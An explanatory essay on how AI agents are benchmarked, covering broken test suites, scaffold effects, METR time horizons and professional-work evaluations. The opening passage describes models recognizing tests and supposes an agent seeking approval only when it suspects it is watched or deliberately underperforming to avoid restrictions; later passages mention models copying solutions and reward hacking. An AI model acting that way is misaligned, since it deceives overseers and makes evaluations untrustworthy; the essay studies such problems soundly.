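While working on the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 also reasoned that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had recognized the situation as a test and was thinking about the grader. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognize tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. Current models are much stronger and may well be better at recognizing tests too.

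An agent that recognizes a test will still get an accurate score for skill if it tries as hard in the test as in real work. Recognizing the test is a bigger problem when the test measures conduct. The wholesaler's agent might ask the finance manager to approve every large payment in the test copy of the accounting system, because it suspects that someone is checking, but skip that step in the real system. A model could also deliberately do worse on a test if it expected a high score to bring restrictions.

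More realistic tests are harder for an agent to recognize as tests. Supplier names like "Test Vendor 3" are easy to remove, but an inbox in which every email matters to the task is also a clue, and adding believable irrelevant emails takes work. Developers can also compare how an agent behaves in tests and in real use. If it asks for approval in 99% of test cases and 80% of real ones, the test score was misleading, whatever the reason for the difference.

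### Suites that agents have nearly solved

Saturation makes strong agents look more alike than they are. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, while the models were improving quickly on longer work. Qodo, a company that sells code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests were short, one-step coding problems. It saw the improvement after it built a new suite of longer tasks.

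Developers usually fix this by switching to a harder suite, which may soon need replacing too. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests in its current index and 14 "legacy" ones. At least three of the legacy tests are earlier versions of current ones.

### Independent audits

A replacement suite needs as much scrutiny as the original. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, often because the tests required a particular class name. The auditor reported this to the suite's maintainers, who did not reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite because models were copying solutions.

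OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read failed attempts for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. The engineers objected to weak tests more often, judging them the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% for the agents. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it.

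Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, including at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests account for some of those passes, and an agent could have guessed, remembered or looked up what the strict tests required. A score higher than the share of sound tasks is therefore a warning sign in itself.

In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing reviews that grade test suites as "Verified", "Flawed" or lacking enough information to decide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents the reviews as a consistent source on the quality of tests. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break one of Epoch's own tests, a board game. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart announced two weeks later, one suite was Verified, three were Flawed, and four of the eight lacked enough information for a verdict. SWE-bench Verified is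 graded "Flawed". Eight suites are too few to estimate how common faults are.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking come with an audit trail. It would include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be the most useful to a buyer. If an agent scores 80% overall but 60% on the cleaner subset, the buyer can use the 60% figure.

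### The model, the scaffold and the budget

Even with sound tasks and graders, a score depends on elicitation. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The effect has since shrunk. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On Benchek and colleagues' bookkeeping tasks, the scaffold mattered little on average but the budget mattered a great deal, so testers can't assume that what they learned about elicitation on one suite applies to the next.

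The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard setup and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports ARC Prize's November figures for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as 70.3% and 100%.

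Such gaps make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same mistake. When both models used the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The right setup depends on what the testers want to know. To compare models, they should hold the scaffold constant, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does. But if they want early warning of a dangerous ability, they should use the strongest scaffold available, because an attacker could do the same.

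Employers want to know what performance they can buy. They would not switch off a model's memory, so the adapted setup is the fairer test for them, provided its features are on sale. By that standard, 100% is a better guide than 70.3% to how well GPT-6.2 Astra can handle such puzzles, though neither score is much of a guide to how well it would do bookkeeping.

A tailored scaffold can also mislead an employer. Epoch AI warns that developers who customize the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the test, and those gains won't carry over to the wholesaler's invoices. A trial that costs $50 is no use as evidence if the wholesaler would pay only $5 for the work. If two engineers spent a month building the scaffold, the cost comparison with the clerk should include their wages. The most informative test for an employer would use a product they can buy, at a price they would pay, on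 tasks the product's developer has never seen. Comparing the result with a score from a standard setup would show how much of it depends on the scaffold.

### What a repair changes

Fixing a test suite also changes what it measures. When OpenAI removed doubtful tasks from SWE-bench, the remaining ones tended to be shorter. Developers had estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) in SWE-bench Verified. The new suite therefore tests small fixes more fairly, but it is less useful for measuring how well agents handle large ones.

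A clearer instruction has a similar effect. Once the November task includes instructions for handling the missing valves, it no longer tests whether the agent notices that it has a decision to make.

Repairs also weaken comparisons over time. In October 2026 Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released a harder version of FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code, not only whether it passes tests. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes scores for the same models on both versions:

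| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The spread between the best and worst of these models grew from 7.6 to 21.6 percentage points, so the new version separates them better. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The models lost between 9 and 26 points each, so no single conversion factor could turn an old score into a new one.

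Testers can continue a trend across benchmark versions only by running old models on the new version. Epoch AI did this for key models in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, and the default graph in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now omits earlier results. Rerunning models costs money, and companies withdraw old ones, so some points on the trend are permanently lost.

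Readers also need to know what changed between versions of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on the June 2026 version of APEX-SWE, a suite of software engineering tasks, and 54.8% on the July version. There is no public explanation for the drop. The new tasks may be harder, or the old graders may have been too lenient. An employer who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

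## What does it mean that an agent can do an eight-hour task?

Percentage scores from different test suites are hard to compare because each depends on the tasks the suite's builders chose. METR, the independent evaluator, tries to get around this by measuring agents in human working time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. When people say that an agent can do an eight-hour task, they usually mean that its 50% time horizon is about eight hours.

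METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates, and the line climbs steeply. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing the graph widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. An eight-hour horizon isn't evidence that an agent could do a job, though it is easily mistaken for it because eight hours sounds like a working day.

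### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 took eight hours. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

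A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be five. METR leaves out failed attempts, and on the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

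METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent, fixes spurious failures on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite (eight times in the original study). Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

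Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the time the task takes a human, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

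Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. For a 16-hour task the difference is −2, and the chance is about 23%. To find the 80% horizon, we set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b) = 4 × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

The same agent therefore has a horizon of either half a working day or less than an hour, depending on how often it has to succeed. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

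Employers would often want a much higher success rate than 80%. The example curve gives a 99% horizon of just over a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because its data can't support them. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. SWE-bench Verified had too many faulty tasks to be used for this.

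A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and an agent's chances on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

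### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

It is tempting to picture an agent as having a fixed risk of failure for each hour of work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) traces this idea to a 2025 analysis by Ord, who found that a constant risk explained METR's data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, and its chance of success would be 2^(−t/h). For an agent with a four-hour horizon, this predicts a sharper fall on long tasks than METR's curve does:

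| Human time for the task | METR's curve (b = 0.6) | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant risk of failure in 2026, after later analyses fitted the data better with a risk that declines as the task goes on. An employer might infer that an agent needs less supervision once it has got through the first few hours.

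*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curve can't support this inference, because it compares different tasks and doesn't track the agent's risk of failure within each one. Suppose half of all tasks are routine for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are tricky, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks, a relative drop of a fifth. Between 15-hour and 16-hour tasks, the relative drop is only about 4%, because the agent fails nearly all the tricky tasks at either length. The hourly risk of failure appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

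### Growth since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

This growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, all the models' horizons come out too long together, and the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task difficulty from models' results and doesn't require new human timings, also found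 a doubling time of six months.

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because an instruction was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the results:

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
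| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. But growth since 2023 looks considerably faster on the new suite. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

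Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates continues. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows nearly fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

The evidence for the recent acceleration is also weaker. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Kwa acknowledges a colleague's objection that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

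### The suite runs out of long tasks

Strong models soon solved most of METR's tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she pointed out that of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

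With so few failures left to fit, small choices in the analysis matter more. Alexander Barry's note for METR (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. If one model has a 20-hour horizon on that suite and another has a 40-hour horizon, we can't conclude that the second is twice as capable, or even that it is better.

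METR published its newest measurement on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' ability to do AI research and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but most of the human times are again estimates, so a "week" is largely an expert's opinion of how long somebody would need.

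The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving on open-ended tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to estimate a trend.

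### Whose eight hours?

An eight-hour horizon describes how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. An agent could also run all night on a problem that an engineer would solve in ten minutes, and that wouldn't lengthen its horizon. The horizon also leaves out what the agent costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR has proposed a separate "expenditure horizon" for this.

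The person whose time is measured is also a newcomer. METR's professionals were skilled, but they had never seen the software they were working on, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters on a small set of problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the software. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

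At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between about 27 and 96 minutes. An employer comparing an agent with an experienced member of staff should therefore use a much shorter time horizon. The clerk at the wholesaler can dismiss a discrepancy in a minute because she knows about the Friday deliveries, while a temp might investigate it all afternoon. An agent that can do the temp's investigation would replace only a minute of the clerk's work.

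ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts works in the opposite direction. If the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished, METR's tasks take longer than their recorded times and the horizons are too short. Kwa counters that many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In any case, a 28–47% increase would be small compared with the difference between a newcomer's time and a maintainer's.

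METR also distinguishes a long task from a long list of short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. If the clerk spends six minutes on each of 400 invoices, her 40 hours of work are mostly a six-minute task repeated 400 times. A better example of a long task is tracing an error through the accounts when each correction reveals another problem.

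An agent with a horizon far shorter than a week may therefore be able to do much of a week's clerical work, if it is reliable enough. The example agent with the four-hour horizon would succeed on about 96% of six-minute tasks. If its success rate on invoices were the same as on METR's software tasks of that length, it would get around 16 wrong every month, which somebody would have to find.

Kwa warns that not every task shorter than an agent's horizon should be delegated to it. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work agents can take over. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

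### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This is broadly true in METR's suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that average success fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of about 0.8.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), however, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that human time was almost no guide to AI difficulty for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, took place in this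 easier range, but the more recent growth from hours to days did not.

Other kinds of work give very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but were growing at a similar rate. Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

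In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer suite of computer tasks, the time a person needs for a task partly predicts whether agents will struggle with it. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those that took less than half an hour. The hard tasks that people finish quickly often depend on reading a screen and reacting to it, which takes a person little time.

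Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. The researchers read transcripts and found that agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given. The clerk's dispute with the valve supplier has both problems, since the supplier may not answer for a week and the reason for the short delivery may be in somebody else's inbox.

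Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on messier tasks but were improving on them at about the same rate as on cleaner ones. This evidence covers only the messiness that METR could include in automatically graded tasks, and automatic grading misses some failures. METR's *Notes* mentions a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

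The time-horizon method fails most clearly on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges compare agents' freelance projects with the work of paid professionals. The index includes the hours each professional spent, so its creators could test METR's assumption that agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The time-horizon curve therefore fitted poorly, and the Center decided not to report horizons for the index.

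The projects range from architecture to audio, and their difficulty for an agent has little to do with how long they take a person. A professional can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game fairly quickly, but agents still can't do either. Some digital art and coding work takes a person hours, while agents finish it in minutes.

This doesn't refute METR's results for software. The index mixes many trades, and longer projects could still be harder within each trade. The best agent succeeded on fewer than one project in six, which is too few successes to estimate well how success changes with project length. But an employer who buys a mix of freelance work can't use an agent's time horizon to decide which projects to give it.

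AI companies' own records suggest that the gap is wide even in technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google.

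These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's method. Naam derived the long horizons from the models' scores on a different index rather than measuring them. If the companies based their task lengths on how long their own staff would need, the difference in speed between a newcomer and a maintainer could also account for a factor of 5 to 18. Even so, the 80% horizon is only minutes inside the companies that build these models, which is good reason to doubt that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks means a week of ordinary work.

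### Tasks that take weeks

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It gives three reasons: the comparison is with newcomers who lack context, the tasks cover a narrow range, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Kwa defends a more limited conclusion. He thinks the growth rate of horizons, and when they will reach one working month (167 hours), matter more than any model's exact horizon. In January 2026 he still gave that date as 2030. If the week-long horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November are right, models would reach a one-month horizon during 2027.

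The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, but most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because the suite contains no tasks in which the agent interacts repeatedly with a person.

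Cotra doubts that the concept still applies once tasks take several weeks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on everything before it. But a month of software development may be a collection of shorter tasks, since one programmer can build a shop's checkout while another builds its inventory system. She suspects that very few projects are a single year-long task in the way that fixing one bug is a single one-hour task. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

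If she is right, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, and others would carry out the parts. The horizon, measured by how long one person working alone would need, could then rise sharply without the agents becoming much better at any single piece of work. Cotra's colleague Tom proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would take, since that time would grow more slowly.

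Cotra doesn't expect this division of labor to work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, including things missing from the plan. She suggests that dividing a six-month project into parts that a team could complete without that understanding might itself be a two-month task, so agents with an 80-hour horizon would still need somebody to divide the project for them.

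## How does agents' work compare with professionals' work?

Three suites test agents on professional work outside programming. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, compare an agent's work with a professional's. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, scores the agent's answers against a rubric. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. People could cite GDPval to claim that AI had overtaken professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to claim that it could do almost none of their work.

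### How the three suites work

The February review by Brand and Burnham compares the designs:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Type of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Freelance projects, mostly with visual or audio output | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law |
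| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had already done them for pay | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the agent receives | Only what it needs | Only what it needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who judges | Experts, who compare two pieces of work | People, who compare the agent's work with the freelancer's | An AI model with a rubric |

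For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, with an average of five people contributing to each task. In one task, the agent is an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. It receives a customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and it has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce a quote in Excel. An expert compares this quote with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

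GDPval's headline score adds wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, so the judges preferred its work more than twice as often as the expert's. Two equally good professionals would win equally often, so by this measure the model was already ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

Some of those tasks have become easier since they were written. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. For example, one task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but an agent can now look up what happened.

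APEX-Agents tasks are shorter than GDPval's, but they include files the agent doesn't need. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European law. The folder contains details of the breach and articles about the law, but also files on another client and on privacy laws outside Europe. A GDPval task based on the wholesaler's November reconciliation would give the agent that month's invoices, orders and delivery notes. An APEX-Agents version would also include duplicates, a half-finished draft and papers from an unrelated project.

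About 90% of the APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer, which an AI model checks for the facts listed in the rubric. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. They are less sure that the difficulty is realistic, because the developers used AI models to make the tasks harder and may have added more awkward cases than a banker or lawyer usually meets. All 480 tasks are public, so future models could be trained on them.

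The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of work that somebody had already completed. The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that need physical labor, such as local photography, and those where the result takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. These freelancers supplied 550 projects. After adding some from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 of the categories.

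Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, called the *deliverable*. The freelancers reported their hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

Freelancers who can choose which old project to sell will presumably pick one that went well, so the agents' work may be compared with better work than the average client receives. Brand and Burnham worry that a payment of $41 may not be enough to get people to describe a job in full detail.

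### How people judge the freelance projects

Judges read the brief, look at the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then compare the agent's work with it. They choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
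3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Unlike GDPval's experts, these judges know which work is the professional's. This could make them look harder for faults in the agent's work.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project with a detailed rubric. They dropped the rubric because an agent could satisfy every item and still produce work that looked unprofessional, especially in design.

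Their judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they saw was bad, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Comparisons between two agents' deliverables are a better test of agreement because the answer was less obvious. The judges agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, compared with 33% for random guessing, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9%. They clearly weren't guessing, but close calls are much harder to judge than obvious failures such as corrupt files. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

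The comparisons between agents are used to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. The professionals' work is fixed at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that judges will prefer the higher-rated side. Elo scores can show progress among agents that still fail almost every task. In October 2025, the six agents tested had automation rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. Their Elo scores ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally scored higher.

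Two other measures use the freelancers' prices. *Dollars earned* adds up the value of the projects an agent completed. Manus, the best agent of October 2025, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so it mostly succeeded on cheap ones. *Autoflation* measures how much cheaper the whole collection becomes if the client always uses the cheapest method that works:

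autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful cost for each project) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose three projects cost $200 each, and an agent completes one of them for $20 and fails the other two. The cheapest successful methods cost $20 + $200 + $200 = $420 instead of $600, so autoflation is 30%. A real client would save less because the formula leaves out the money spent on the two failed attempts and the work of finding out which attempt succeeded.

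### One project in detail

In one of the projects, the client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with a point at each end). The freelancer had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The only input was an image containing a photo of the old ring and a table of its specifications.

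To do this, an agent has to work out the ring's shape from the photo and measurements and build it in 3D software. It can't just swap the stones, because the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, have to fit the new outline, including its two points. The agent then has to set up materials and lighting for each kind of gold and produce the pictures.

In the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent as a critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

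Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but the Center for AI Safety says the ring would not be accepted as finished work. Closer inspection showed simple rounded prongs, which the Center called low-effort. Either the critic let the prongs through or the agent ran out of budget before it could fix them.

The ring therefore counts as a complete failure, just as an empty file would. That score is fair as a measure of whether the agent could replace the freelancer on this project. But it doesn't show how useful the work might be to a jeweler, who could perhaps correct the prongs much faster than model the whole ring.

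### Why the scores differed so widely

GPT-5.2 was evaluated on both of the tests that compare agents with professionals. At its highest reasoning setting, it won or tied on 71% of GDPval's tasks. It completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* at the medium setting, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. The difference in settings can't explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from differences between the tests.

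The type of output probably matters most. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document or a spreadsheet, while the freelance projects often end in a video, a 3D model or a piece of music, which AI models were much worse at producing and checking. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons judges gave in about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one fault. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and others drew a house whose appearance changed between views.

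The projects that agents did complete support this explanation. They included written reports, code for interactive charts, logos and several audio jobs, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. Agents already had some success with freelance projects that resembled the work in GDPval, or where a specialized tool could do most of the work.

The source of the tasks also contributes. A freelance project contains whatever a paying client wanted, including many small details that take time to get right. An expert who invents a task for a test is likely to choose one with fewer such details. The freelance projects are also longer, but length alone explains little, because agents did no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

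GDPval and the freelance projects both give the agent everything it needs and nothing else, so missing context doesn't distinguish them. APEX-Agents requires the agent to find the right files first, which may help explain why its scores were far below GDPval's even though its tasks take people only two hours. The agent also has to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage common Python functions that a model could call directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler scaffold would raise the scores.

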